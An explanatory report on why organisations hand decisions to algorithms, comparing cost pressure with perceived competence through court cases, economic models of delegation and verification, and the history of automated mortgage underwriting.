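# Why organisations hand decisions to algorithms: cost pressure, perceived competence and AI oversight

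## What it means to hand a decision to an algorithm

An organisation delegates a decision to an algorithm when the algorithm's output takes effect unless someone intervenes, as when a loan is approved, a post is removed or a driver is assigned a route. Lenders, trading firms, online platforms, delivery companies and benefit offices have all done this, often with software that nobody involved thought intelligent. Two competing explanations are cost pressure and perceived competence. Cost pressure means any gain from replacing human decisions, such as lower wages, higher speed or more capacity, other than better decisions. Perceived competence means how accurate the organisation believes the algorithm to be at the specific task, compared with the people it would replace. Which explanation is right matters for AI oversight, because an organisation that delegates to save money may carry on after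 learning that its system makes more mistakes than its staff did.

### A loan refused on a score

In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman whom court papers call OQ. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores people's creditworthiness by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave alike. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the weightings as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

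The dispute reached the EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), which disagreed with SCHUFA's position that only the bank decides. A German court had already found that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, a score that is too low leads to refusal "in almost all cases". On that finding, the CJEU held that producing the score was an automated decision. The German court had also pointed out that if only the bank decided, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation of the decision, and the bank could not give her one because it does not know how SCHUFA arrived at the score. The ruling did not outlaw scoring altogether. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court still had to check whether national law contained a valid exception.

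SCHUFA and the court disagreed about decision authority, the power to settle a case so that the outcome takes effect unless someone intervenes. Delegation means giving an algorithm that power rather than using its output as advice, which is all the banks had formally bought.

### Degrees of delegation

Arrangements between people and algorithms differ most usefully in what happens when the person does nothing.

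| Arrangement | The person's part | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Weighs the output with other evidence and decides | There is no decision |
| Decision with human approval | Accepts or rejects a proposed outcome | The case waits |
| Decision with override | May replace the outcome with another | The algorithm's outcome stands |
| Decision without review | None, unless someone affected complains | The algorithm's outcome stands |

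An organisation can switch between consulting an algorithm and delegating decisions to it without changing the software. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) gives the example of an AI that recommends how to share out work. One office treats the recommendations as advice, and a manager decides whether to adopt each one. Another delegates the decision by making the same recommendations default assignments, and employees must justify any override.

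The degree of delegation also does not show how capable the software is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and sorts systems by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only do arithmetic has a great deal if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

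Many organisations combine the arrangements through referral, a rule that sends cases the algorithm cannot settle with confidence to a person. The same lender can then decide clear applications without review and treat the score as advice on doubtful ones. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives an example of fuller delegation. A bank's system profiles customers' spending and repayments and decides in real time whether to offer a higher credit limit. No employee looks at the case unless the customer challenges the result.

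The line between a human's rule and an algorithm's decision is harder to draw. In the ICO's example of a mere rule, a business chooses in advance which payment cards to take, so a human has already made the decision when the till rejects a card. The ICO does count it as a decision when a lettings platform uses a person's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour to work out whether to let them rent. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) places human authority earlier, when an executive approves the objectives and thresholds. The ICO does not accept design work as meaningful human involvement, because a designer cannot alter a particular outcome. These positions are compatible because the executive authorised a policy but no human decided the individual case, and delegation concerns the individual case.

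An algorithm can make a decision even when people are present throughout the process. Polish job centres profiled unemployed people by algorithm between 2014 and 2019. According to the civil-society publication GISWatch, frontline staff conducted a computer-based interview and supplied the inputs, the program scored each entry from 0 to 8, and the resulting profile determined what help the person could apply for.

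### Formal and real authority

Requiring human approval does not guarantee human control, even though it looks safe because each case waits for a person. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority, terms that are standard in economics. Their everyday example is a company whose shareholders have limited control over the board. Top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

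Their model has a boss and a subordinate choosing among projects. The boss learns which project is best for her with probability E, and the subordinate learns the payoffs with probability e. If she is informed, she chooses for herself and earns B. If only he is informed, she accepts his proposal, which is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his preferences fit hers. Before subtracting the cost of her own investigation, she can expect

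E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

The subordinate has real authority when he is informed and his supervisor is not. This happens with probability (1 − E)·e, where E is the probability that the supervisor is informed and e is the probability that the subordinate is. If she would know the right answer in 10% of cases and he knows it in 90%, she approves proposals she cannot judge 81% of the time, even though she keeps the formal right to refuse any of them.

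She has good reason to limit her checking. Knowing the answer herself adds (1 − αe)·B to her payoff, so she stops investigating when further effort would outweigh that gain. The better informed and better aligned the subordinate, the less she gains from checking him. She also checks each subordinate less when she has more of them to watch or when deadlines are tight. Suppose a project earns money only for a period T and review delays its start. If future income is not discounted, Aghion and Tirole's condition for approving without any check is that α/(1 − α) is at least h·T, where h is the initial rate at which a review would find the answer. If α is 0.9 and h is one per hour, she skips the check on any project that earns money for nine hours or less.

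The model also shows why a boss has less control when she can only override a decision than when she must approve it first. Under what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the subordinate acts first and the boss can reverse his decision later, at a cost. She steps in only when the loss from his decision is larger than the cost of reversing it, so smaller mistakes stand.

Only part of this applies to software. A central reason for giving a human subordinate formal authority is that he works harder when nobody can overrule him, but that incentive has no effect on a credit score. The part about information and time applies even more strongly, because an algorithm can produce proposals much faster than a person can look into them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, warn that in high-volume settings a nominally supervised system can become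 a rubber stamp. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) adds that whoever controls which options and evidence reach the decision-maker shapes the decision, even without the right to approve it.

Courts have had to judge this on the facts. Uber argued that staff on its risk team in Kraków investigated by hand each time its systems signalled possible fraud by a driver. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this review was much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's case note *April 2023* (2023). Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) describes the same finding as a rejection of Uber's "human in the loop" defence.

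The conditions for a real review are fairly uncontroversial. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. The ICO's draft sets much the same conditions. It also requires the person to act before the outcome reaches anyone, and rules out spot checks because the unchecked cases then have no human involvement. The test matters a good deal in Britain, where the law has broadly allowed significant automated decisions with safeguards since 5 February 2026. It used to prohibit them with narrow exceptions, as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

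Surveys mostly measure formal authority. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites 2024 figures from UK financial firms showing that 55% of their AI applications involved automated decision-making, but only 2% of the automated uses were fully autonomous. It also reports that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support", since the legal category of automated decision-making applies only where meaningful human involvement is absent. The ICO infers that people remain involved, which may be right, but the classification alone cannot show this.

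Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, with a correction for subordinates who withhold proposals they expect to be rejected. The count has a different weakness for algorithms, because a reviewer who overrides one case in a hundred may be overseeing an excellent system or may not be reading the files. Telling these apart requires an independent check of which decisions were wrong.

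### Intelligent, accurate, or worth the price

People who say that an organisation "believed in" its algorithm may mean that it thought the system was intelligent, in the sense of understanding the case as a person would, that it thought the system was accurate at one narrow task, or that it thought the system was good enough for the price.

An organisation can believe that a system is accurate without believing that it is intelligent, just as people trust a bathroom scale over a guess without thinking the scale intelligent. SCHUFA's method assumes only that people with similar records repay alike, and a bank can find that assumption useful without believing that the score reflects any understanding of OQ's life. Organisations have often delegated decisions to systems they did not think intelligent, but this does not show that competence was irrelevant, because they may still have been quite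 sure that the systems were accurate.

A manager may also consider software better value for money while believing that experienced staff would make fewer mistakes, if the software's mistakes cost little enough. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that AI attracts organisations even when its accuracy is imperfect, because it saves managers' attention and the cost of searching for options. In the theoretical model in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019), people delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would have made the decision better.

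Trust is the willingness to depend on a system without checking it. It may rest on perceived competence or on habit, a vendor's name or a lack of time. The person who delegates to a system need not be the one who trusts it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* points out that employees may have to follow a system they distrust. Staff opinions of the software may therefore reveal little about why management installed it.

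### What each explanation predicts

If cost drives delegation, we would expect organisations to hand over decisions first where staff are expensive, there are millions of cases or an answer is due in seconds, and to hand over more when a backlog builds. Learning that the system is a few percentage points less accurate than the staff should make little difference to how much they delegate.

If perceived competence drives delegation, organisations should delegate according to how accurate and confident the software is. They would give it authority after a trial in which it beat the staff, and take that authority back after a run of visible errors. They would refer cases to human reviewers based on the system's uncertainty, however long the queue for review. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) comes close to formalising this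 idea. It adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to a firm with an AI that finds the firm's best option with probability E, and an employee whose own preferred option is worth αB to the firm. If E is at least α, the firm should give the AI authority, because the employee's choice is worth no more than the E·B the firm can expect from the AI alone. The employee keeps authority when the AI is weak and the employee's interests are close to the firm's. However, a better AI tempts employees to "fall asleep at the wheel", so a firm may prefer a less reliable one. Saving money cannot explain these results, because the AI in the model costs nothing extra to run and the firm's payoff excludes wages.

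In real organisations, cost pressure and perceived competence are often hard to separate. A large volume of cases makes human review expensive, and it also leaves a large record of past cases from which to build an accurate model. A short deadline makes speed more valuable and causes people to make more mistakes, which improves the software's relative accuracy. The ICO's assessment reports that about 1% of small UK businesses used automated decision-making in 2024, against 10% of large ones, and suggests that larger organisations hold richer data, operate at scale and can better afford to build or buy the systems. Those reasons involve both cost and competence. The stakes of a decision make the two even harder to tell apart. Aghion and Tirole predict that bosses give away the decisions that matter least to them, and settling small loans on a score alone would fit that prediction whether the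 lender was saving money or trusted the score.

The informative cases are those where cost and perceived competence favour different choices, such as when an organisation delegates to a system it thinks is worse than its staff, or refuses a cheap system because it doubts the results.

Consistency and blame avoidance could also lead organisations to delegate, even without cost pressure or perceived competence. The ICO lists consistency beside speed and scale among the usual reasons for adoption. An organisation may want every office to treat like cases alike even if the average decision gets no better and no cheaper. It would then delegate most where human decision-makers disagree with each other most. Escaping blame is, strictly, a gain that does not come from better decisions, but it has little to do with wages or volume. An organisation with this motive would delegate unpopular decisions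 that someone might have to answer for. OQ's case shows how the opportunity to avoid blame arises, because the scorer attributed the decision to the bank and the bank could not explain the score. The case does not show that any bank bought scores for that purpose. Experiments on how people assign blame are better suited to that question.

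## When cost favours an algorithm its owner thinks is worse

A firm can save money by handing decisions to an algorithm that it believes makes more mistakes than its staff. Simple arithmetic shows when this happens, and why the firm may gain while society as a whole loses.

### The cost condition

Take a firm that can have each case decided by a person or by an algorithm. Let c be the cost of making one decision, e the proportion of decisions that the firm believes will be wrong, and L the harm that one wrong decision does to everyone affected, in money. The firm pays for only part of that harm, through refunds, lost customers, lawsuits or fines. The fraction it pays is its borne share, s. With H for human and A for algorithm, a human decision costs the firm c_H + s·L·e_H and an algorithmic one costs it c_A + s·L·e_A. Delegation is cheaper for the firm when

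c_H − c_A > s·L·(e_A − e_H).

The left side is the saving on each case, which is the simplest form of cost pressure. The right side is the extra harm the firm expects to pay for if the algorithm is worse. Perceived competence affects only the right side, and its effect is smaller when the firm bears a smaller share of the harm.

Suppose a firm can pay a person $12 per case or run an algorithm for $0.20. The person gets 4% of cases wrong, the algorithm gets 7% wrong, and each error does $1,000 of harm. Delegating to the algorithm saves $11.80 per case and adds an average of $30 of harm, so the firm delegates if it bears less than 11.80/30, or about 39%, of the harm. Counting all the harm, the cost per case rises from $52 to $70.20. A firm that bears 20% of the harm gains $5.80 on each case it delegates, while other people bear the remaining $24 of added harm.

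Small changes move the threshold a lot. If the algorithm's error rate falls to 6%, the firm delegates whenever the share it bears is below 59%. If the human costs $8 instead of $12, the threshold drops to 26%.

Delegating to a worse algorithm can still reduce total costs, including the harm from errors. Even a firm that paid for all the harm would accept an algorithm with an error rate up to 1.18 percentage points higher than its staff's, because the saving would cover the extra damage. At 5% errors, the algorithm's full cost is $50.20 per case, compared with $52 for the human. Delegation causes a net loss when the error gap is too large for the saving to cover the extra harm, but the firm pays for too little of that harm to be deterred.

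The condition leaves out the cost of building the system, among other things that matter in practice. If a firm spends $2 million on a system and uses it for 100,000 cases, the build cost adds $20 to each decision, which makes the system more expensive than the human, who costs $12 per decision. Over ten million cases, it adds only $0.20. High volume can therefore favour delegation even when the algorithm is no better at the task.

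A firm may also favour an algorithm it thinks is worse because it bears very different shares of the harm from different kinds of error. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment that might be fraudulent. The bank has to predict whether the payment is fraudulent, and also judge how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer or let a thief through. If the bank must refund stolen money but owes nothing for a refused purchase, it has a reason to prefer an algorithm that stops more fraud by turning away more honest customers, even if it makes more errors in total.

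Agrawal and colleagues wrote that the substitution of machines for people had so far "focused mainly on cost considerations", and they included reliability in those considerations, along with price and the ability to scale. Counting reliability as a cost mixes the cost explanation with the competence explanation.

### Adding referral

A firm can also let the algorithm decide most cases and refer the rest to people. Suppose staff review 10% of cases at $12 each, which adds $1.20 to the average cost per case. If the review cuts errors from 7% to 4%, it prevents an average of $30 of harm per case, and the firm keeps the review as long as the firm bears more than 4% of that harm.

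| Borne share | Human decides all | Algorithm decides all | Algorithm with good referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $12.80 | **$1.60** | $2.20 |
| 20% | $20.00 | $14.20 | **$9.40** |
| 60% | $36.00 | $42.20 | **$25.40** |
| 100% | $52.00 | $70.20 | **$41.40** |

*Cost per case to the firm, including its share of the harm. Bold marks the cheapest arrangement.*

With referral this good, paying people to decide everything is never the cheapest choice, for the firm or for society. But the algorithm has to identify its own doubtful cases very accurately. With reviewers who still get 4% of their cases wrong, overall errors fall from 7% to 4% only if the algorithm would have been wrong on about 34% of the cases it refers. If the firm instead picked the same number of cases at random, the same reviewers would cut errors only to 6.7%, and the review would save the firm money only if the firm bore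 more than 40% of the harm.

Poor review that reduces errors only to 6.9% is worth even less, preventing $1 of harm for every $1.20 spent. No firm would keep it if it compared only the spending with the harm prevented, even if the firm bore all the harm, and society gains nothing from it either. A firm that drops human review in this case does so because the review did not work, though from outside this looks much like dropping it to save money.

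### Which factor predicts better

Given the condition, whether cost or accuracy matters more seems to depend on which of them varies more across the cases studied.

In a hypothetical industry, every firm pays staff $12 per case, can buy an algorithm for $0.20 per case and bears 20% of the $1,000 harm from each error. A firm delegates if the algorithm saves more than the firm's share of the harm from the extra errors. The algorithm's error rate is one to nine percentage points higher than the staff's, depending on the firm's task, so firms with a gap below 5.9 points delegate and the others do not. A researcher would conclude that accuracy predicts delegation perfectly and that cost has no effect. In a second industry, firms follow the same rule and all have a gap of three points, but their staff cost between $3 and $30 per case. Firms that pay staff more than $6.20 delegate, and the researcher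 would conclude that cost alone explains delegation.

The share of the harm that a firm pays for also affects this comparison. If it pays for 2%, each extra percentage point of error costs it 20 cents, and the algorithm would have to be 59 points worse than the staff to cancel the $11.80 saving. Even large differences in accuracy will then predict very little about whether the firm delegates. Each point costs $10 when the firm pays for all the harm, so fairly small differences in accuracy determine the choice. A finding that accuracy drives delegation among firms that pay for their own mistakes may therefore be weak evidence about organisations whose mistakes fall on other people.

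Evidence is more informative when one factor changes and the others stay the same, such as when staff costs rise suddenly but the software does not change. Even then, a firm far from its threshold may not react. A firm that bears 2% of the harm would delegate at either $8 or $12 per case, so its failure to respond to a wage change would not show that wages were irrelevant.

### When a better algorithm makes staff try less

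So far the human's error rate has been a fixed number. Athey and colleagues let human performance depend on the AI, and their formulas show how much a firm can lose when a better AI makes its employees less diligent.

As before, the AI finds the firm's best project with probability E. That project is worth B to the firm and βb to the employee. The employee's favourite project is worth αB to the firm and b to him. He becomes informed about the projects with probability e, which rises with his effort. Whichever of the two has authority chooses the project if informed, and otherwise accepts the other's recommendation.

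If the AI has authority, the employee's work matters only when the AI has no answer, so his marginal benefit from effort is (1 − E)·b. If the employee has authority, he can always act on what he finds. If he finds nothing, he can still follow the AI's suggestion, so his marginal benefit is (1 − E·β)·b. Since β is at most 1, he tries at least as hard when he has authority. In both cases, he tries less as the AI improves.

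The firm can lose more from this than it gains from the AI. In the paper's numerical version, b is 1, α is 0.8 and effort costs the employee e²/2, so he sets his effort equal to its marginal benefit. Without an AI he always finds the answer, and the firm earns 0.8B. If the firm gives authority to an AI that succeeds half the time, the employee's success rate also drops to a half. The firm then earns 0.5B from the AI and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8B from the employee, for a total of 0.7B. The AI would have to succeed more than 75% of the time for the firm to be better off with it. If the firm leaves authority with the employee and β is 0.5, it still earns only 0.725B, because the AI's advice gives him a fallback and he makes less effort.

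A firm might therefore want a weaker AI than it could have. With the smooth effort costs of this example, though, the firm's best choice is always either no AI or the best one available. Weakening the AI makes sense when the employee's effort stays high until the AI handles a certain share of cases, then drops sharply. If the employee stays fully diligent until the AI handles 40% of cases but gives up beyond that, an AI with a 40% success rate earns the firm 0.88B and one with an 80% success rate earns it only 0.8B. Athey and colleagues call the weakened version "unreliable AI". They also describe an "antagonistic AI", which the firm biases towards projects the employee dislikes, so that he works harder to avoid having to accept its suggestions.

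The mechanism is plausible, but several assumptions behind these results favour the AI or the firm. In the basic model, the AI gives either the right answer or none, and everyone knows how good it is. If employees' effort depends instead on how good they think the AI is, an overrated AI could reduce that effort as much as a good one would. The model also leaves out bonuses and other rewards for effort, which a firm would probably try before deliberately making its AI worse.

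For this report, the model's largest omission is the employee's wage. Suppose the firm could dismiss the employee and save his wage. With an AI that succeeds half the time, the firm would earn 0.5B from the AI alone, or 0.8B minus the wage from the employee alone. If the wage were above 0.3B, the firm would earn more from the AI, even though the employee makes better decisions. The model shows that perceived competence should refer to how well people and software perform together, but not that firms will choose the more competent option when it costs more.

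### When people stop checking

The referral example assumed that reviewers do review. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), an employee can choose to do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI and pass the result on unchecked. His employer sees whether the task succeeds but does not control how he does it.

The employee prefers an unchecked handover to manual work when the effort he saves outweighs the extra risk of failure. This condition has the same form as the firm's cost condition, with his own stake in success in place of s·L. In the main example, he succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and success is worth 14 units more to him than failure. He therefore loses 1.4 units on average from the AI's lower accuracy, and is better off handing over the task unchecked if doing it by hand would take more than 1.4 units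 of effort. His employer has 26 units at stake and counts only 30% of the effort saved, so it loses from every unchecked handover in the example.

Checking can still rescue the arrangement, but he has to find it worthwhile. Let q be the chance that the AI is wrong, V the value to him of catching an error, r the rate at which the first bit of effort catches errors, and k the cost of that effort per unit. He skips checking altogether if

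q·V·r < k.

For an employee who needs 2.5 units of effort to do the task by hand, the value of catching an error, V, is 8, after allowing for the work of redoing the task and the chance of getting it wrong again. If the AI's error rate, q, is 35% and k is 1, he checks only if r, his efficiency at catching errors, is above about 0.36. If the AI were right 95% of the time, that threshold would be seven times as high. Checking less is sensible from his point of view because there are fewer errors to find, but it also makes him less likely to catch the errors that remain.

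A better AI can make results worse. Suppose someone needs only one unit of effort to do the task by hand and is poor at spotting errors. When the AI is right 65% of the time, he does the work himself and succeeds 75% of the time. When the AI improves to 70%, the expected loss from using it falls to 0.7 units, less than the effort he saves, so he hands the task over without checking and his success rate drops to 70%. His choice depends on how accurate he believes the AI is, so if he wrongly believed it had improved from 65% to 70%, he would still hand the task over and the success rate would drop to 65%.

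Huang and colleagues also add a limit on time or attention. Some employees who would rather do the work by hand then no longer can, and those who are bad at checking hand it to the AI without checking the output. In usage records, their reliance on the AI would look the same as confidence in it.

The sudden switches in the model come partly from the assumption that the benefit of delegation rises linearly with the amount delegated, so an employee delegates everything or nothing. Adding a cost of reliance that rises at an increasing rate leads some employees to delegate only part of their work, but the conflict between employee and employer remains.

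The evidence for all this is thin. To illustrate how to fit the model to data, Huang and colleagues used one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases, counting a reading as successful only if it matched expert labels on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI's output, and took about a third less time with it. This is consistent with trading accuracy for speed, but the difference in accuracy is only two cases.

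The model explains how the share of a harm that a decision-maker bears can shrink inside an organisation. If an employer bears 40% of a $1,000 harm, and bonuses and discipline pass half of that loss on to the employee, the employee acts as though each error cost $200. Staff with formal authority over every case may therefore delegate to an algorithm without checking it, even if their employer would never approve.

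### When deciding gets cheap faster than checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem to a whole economy and ask what happens as AI improves. They compare the cost of having an AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. In the simplest version, the cost to automate a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power, so doubling the computing power doubles the share of tasks worth automating until none are left. The verification cost is

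w·t / S,

where w is the expert's wage, t is how long it takes for the truth about the outcome to emerge, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. A compiler reveals some mistakes in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show itself.

Firms in the model automate a task when the AI costs less than the human wage, and they can afford to verify it when the verification cost is below a budget, B. Some tasks are therefore cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues call this set of tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone", and firms in the model still deploy AI for them. The automation rule contains no error rate, so it amounts to the cost condition with the right side set to zero.

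How much a firm will spend on checking depends on the share of the harm it bears. In the worked example, a check that caught every one of the algorithm's errors would prevent $70 of harm per case. If the check cost $12, a firm would pay for it only if it bore more than about 17% of the harm. Below that share, deploying the algorithm unchecked makes financial sense for the firm, even though checking every case would be well worth it to society. Similarly, in the paper's model, the effort firms put into verification approaches zero as the share of the social cost they have to absorb approaches zero. Firms also underinvest in checking because the tools and precedents it produces help their competitors.

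Automation can make checking harder by removing the work that would have trained future checkers. In the model, people's long-run experience equals the time they spend on ordinary tasks and deliberate practice, divided by the rate at which their skills fade. If ordinary work takes up 40% of their time and practice 10%, and automation cuts ordinary work to 10%, experience eventually falls by 60%. Verifying any given task then costs two and a half times as much, unless people practise more or wages change.

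A summary by MIT Sloan describes verification as a "stubborn plateau" beside the falling cost of automation. The paper's model assumes that computing power grows, and it takes wages and verification budgets as given. Even then, the gap has to widen only if nothing expands the capacity to check. Catalini and colleagues show that practice, better monitoring tools and greater liability would each expand it. MIT Sloan likewise recommends investing in tools to monitor outputs and bringing people back in when needed. The paper's sketch of how a firm would choose its verification budget also includes a force against this widening, since a firm that deploys more AI has more harm at stake and so more reason to pay for verification.

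More experienced checkers may not help as much as the basic formula suggests. In another part of the paper, expert wages can rise faster than experience. If wages grow with experience to the power of 1.5, an expert with four times the experience works four times as fast but earns eight times the wage, which doubles the cost of verification. Training more experts then makes checking cheaper only if the extra supply holds their wages down.

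The formula also treats a long wait for the truth as a large cost, because somebody remains responsible in the meantime. This is reasonable for a single large investment but much less so for millions of similar decisions. A firm could check 1,000 randomly chosen decisions at $12 each and learn that its algorithm's error rate was 7%, give or take about 1.6 points. That would cost $12,000 whether the algorithm had made a hundred thousand decisions or a hundred million. The firm could then tell whether its algorithm was worse than its staff. Mistakes in the unchecked files would remain, but high verification costs are a better reason for leaving them uncorrected than for not knowing how many there are.

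The paper's predictions about the wider economy depend on a stronger assumption, that only verified AI work adds to output in its production equation. An algorithm that is right 93% of the time would then contribute nothing on the cases nobody could afford to check, which is hard to believe. The argument that firms will deploy unverified systems does not need this assumption, but the warning of a "Hollow Economy", with high measured output and little real value, depends heavily on it.

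Firms can also use one AI to check another, and this gets cheaper as computing does. Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker built like the system it checks will share its blind spots. They assume this penalty is large but do not measure it. Suppose the firm in the worked example adds a second AI for another $0.20 per case and believes it catches 90% of errors, but it actually catches 10%. Leaving aside the cost of corrections, the firm thinks its error rate has fallen to 0.7%, when it is actually 6.3%. Its staff have an error rate of 4%, so its managers could sincerely say they had chosen the more accurate system. The firm would now delegate at any borne share, even if it had to pay for all the harm.

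## Credit scoring and automated underwriting

American lenders had used scores to approve credit cards and car loans for decades before they used them for mortgages and small business loans in the 1990s. Some of the new systems imitated human underwriters, the staff who judge whether a loan is safe. Others predicted default from records of past loans and might do better than the underwriters. Lenders adopted both kinds within a few years of each other, so their choices give some idea of whether they wanted to cut costs or make better decisions.

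### From score to decision

*Small Business Loans, Small Banks and a Big Change in Technology* (Feldman, 1997) describes how credit scoring works. Analysts look for the characteristics that best predict repayment, such as existing debts and past late payments, and give each one a numerical weight. An applicant's weighted characteristics add up to a score. The lender chooses its cutoffs. It might approve everyone above one score, reject everyone below a lower one and have a person review the applications in between.

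The arithmetic can be simple enough to do by hand. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) reprints a worksheet from Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. The underwriter added up risk units for the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, the share of income needed for debt payments, the credit score and other credit information. A loan with 15 units or fewer met Freddie Mac's standards.

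Other systems estimate the probability of default directly, which makes it easier to see where the cutoffs should go. Suppose a $20,000 loan earns the lender $1,000 if the borrower repays and loses it $19,000 if the borrower defaults. If the probability of default is p, the lender expects to make

1,000·(1 − p) − 19,000·p = 1,000 − 20,000·p

dollars before the cost of handling the application. Ignoring that cost, it should approve anyone whose p is below 5%.

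A human review is worth paying for only near the cutoff. If a review costs $300 and catches half of the people who would default, without rejecting anyone who would repay, the lender gains when the probability of default, p, is between about 3.2% and 6.7%. If the review costs $100, the range widens to about 1.1% to 8.6%. The share of cases that the software decides alone therefore depends on staff costs as well as the quality of the score.

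Loan Prospector, which Freddie Mac released to lenders in 1995, sorted most applications for conventional mortgages into two groups, "accept" and "caution". A loan in the "caution" group could still qualify, but only after a person had underwritten it. The software could therefore approve a loan, but only a person could refuse one. American lenders must also give applicants their reasons for refusing a loan.

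### A system that copied the underwriters

When interest rates fall, many homeowners replace their mortgages at the same time, and lenders need many more underwriters for a few months. Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003), who worked at Freddie Mac, report in *Automated Underwriting* that during the refinancing boom of 1992 and 1993, approved loans took an average of two months to close and borrowers struggled to get a lender on the phone. They name this bottleneck as a key reason for developing automated systems.

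Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, had run short of qualified underwriters in an earlier boom. In 1991 it began work on the Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System (CLUES), which went into service in February 1993. Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner (1995) list its aims as more capacity and productivity, more consistent underwriting and a lower cost per loan. CLUES took information from the application, the credit report and the property appraisal, and either approved the loan or sent it to a human underwriter. Countrywide funded the approved loans without further review. By 1995, CLUES was processing more than 8,500 loans a month.

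The developers of CLUES, Countrywide's automated underwriting system, wrote its rules by watching expert underwriters, without any statistical analysis of which loans went bad. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, report that Countrywide's main goal was more loans per employee and that it did not set out to change its lending standards. This is probably about as close to pure cost pressure as real cases come. Countrywide may have expected CLUES to be more consistent than its average underwriter, but it had little reason to expect a system that copied its experts to make better decisions than they did.

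Expert systems of this kind later lost ground, largely because of doubts about their accuracy. Foote and colleagues call them a dead end, and quote an industry professional who recalled that "by 1995 their accuracy was seriously questioned". Mortgage defaults are rare, so a single underwriter sees too few of them to learn how much a large down payment makes up for a poor credit record, and has to guess. Software that copied underwriters copied those guesses too. The industry moved to software that predicted default better rather than returning to human underwriting, which suggests that accuracy mattered more for choosing between systems than for deciding whether to automate.

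### Separating automation from better prediction

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released their systems at about the same time. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector applied new rules based on statistical analysis of past loans, while early versions of Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter mostly automated the manual guidelines its lenders already followed. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan used this difference to separate the effect of automation from the effect of better prediction.

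The researchers identified nine early users of Loan Prospector and 17 of Desktop Underwriter, and followed about 675,000 home purchase loans from 1992 to 1996. To measure how the statistical rules affected lending, they compared the two groups of lenders before and after 1994, matching loans by ZIP code, year, borrower's income group and type of buyer. The comparison stops in 1996 because Fannie Mae adopted similar rules around 1997. They also compared each early user with three similar lenders that had adopted neither system, to measure the effect on processing time.

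| | Loan Prospector | Early Desktop Underwriter |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | New, statistical | Mostly existing manual rules |
| Time from application to closing | 3.6 days shorter | 3.0 days shorter |
| Time from application to refusal | 11.3 days shorter | 6.2 days shorter |
| House prices by 1996 where early users had more of the market | 1.5% higher | No significant difference |

*Estimates from Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, relative to similar lenders without either system. The house price figure is for a one standard deviation larger market share.*

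Both systems saved a few days, so most of that gain came from automation itself rather than the new rules. Loans of more than 2.5 times the borrower's income made up 22% of lending on average, and the new rules raised this share by about two percentage points, or about 10%, at Loan Prospector lenders relative to Desktop Underwriter lenders.

Lending changed because the two sets of rules treated income differently. Manual guidelines typically limited debt payments to 36% of a borrower's income, with some room for discretion. Loan Prospector accepted ratios as high as 72% in some cases, usually when the borrower had a strong credit score, a large down payment or plenty of savings. Foote and colleagues explain that this was reasonable because statistical models showed that the initial ratio of payments to income predicted default only weakly. People often default after losing a job, and someone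 with no income cannot make the payments even if their initial ratio was low. Credit scores predicted default much better. Freddie Mac found that borrowers scoring below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those above 660.

The evidence that the rules caused the larger loans is fairly strong, because the effect was close to zero among loans sold to Fannie Mae or backed by the government's FHA and VA programmes, which had separate limits that Loan Prospector could not relax. The size of the effect is less certain. The estimated increase in high loan-to-income lending fell from around 30% in a March 2024 draft of the study, titled *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, to around 18% in the November 2024 version and about 10% in the 2026 revision. Foote and colleagues disagree with Johnson and Tzur-Ilan about whether the technology helped cause the housing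 boom of the 2000s, but both groups find that it led lenders to approve larger loans relative to income.

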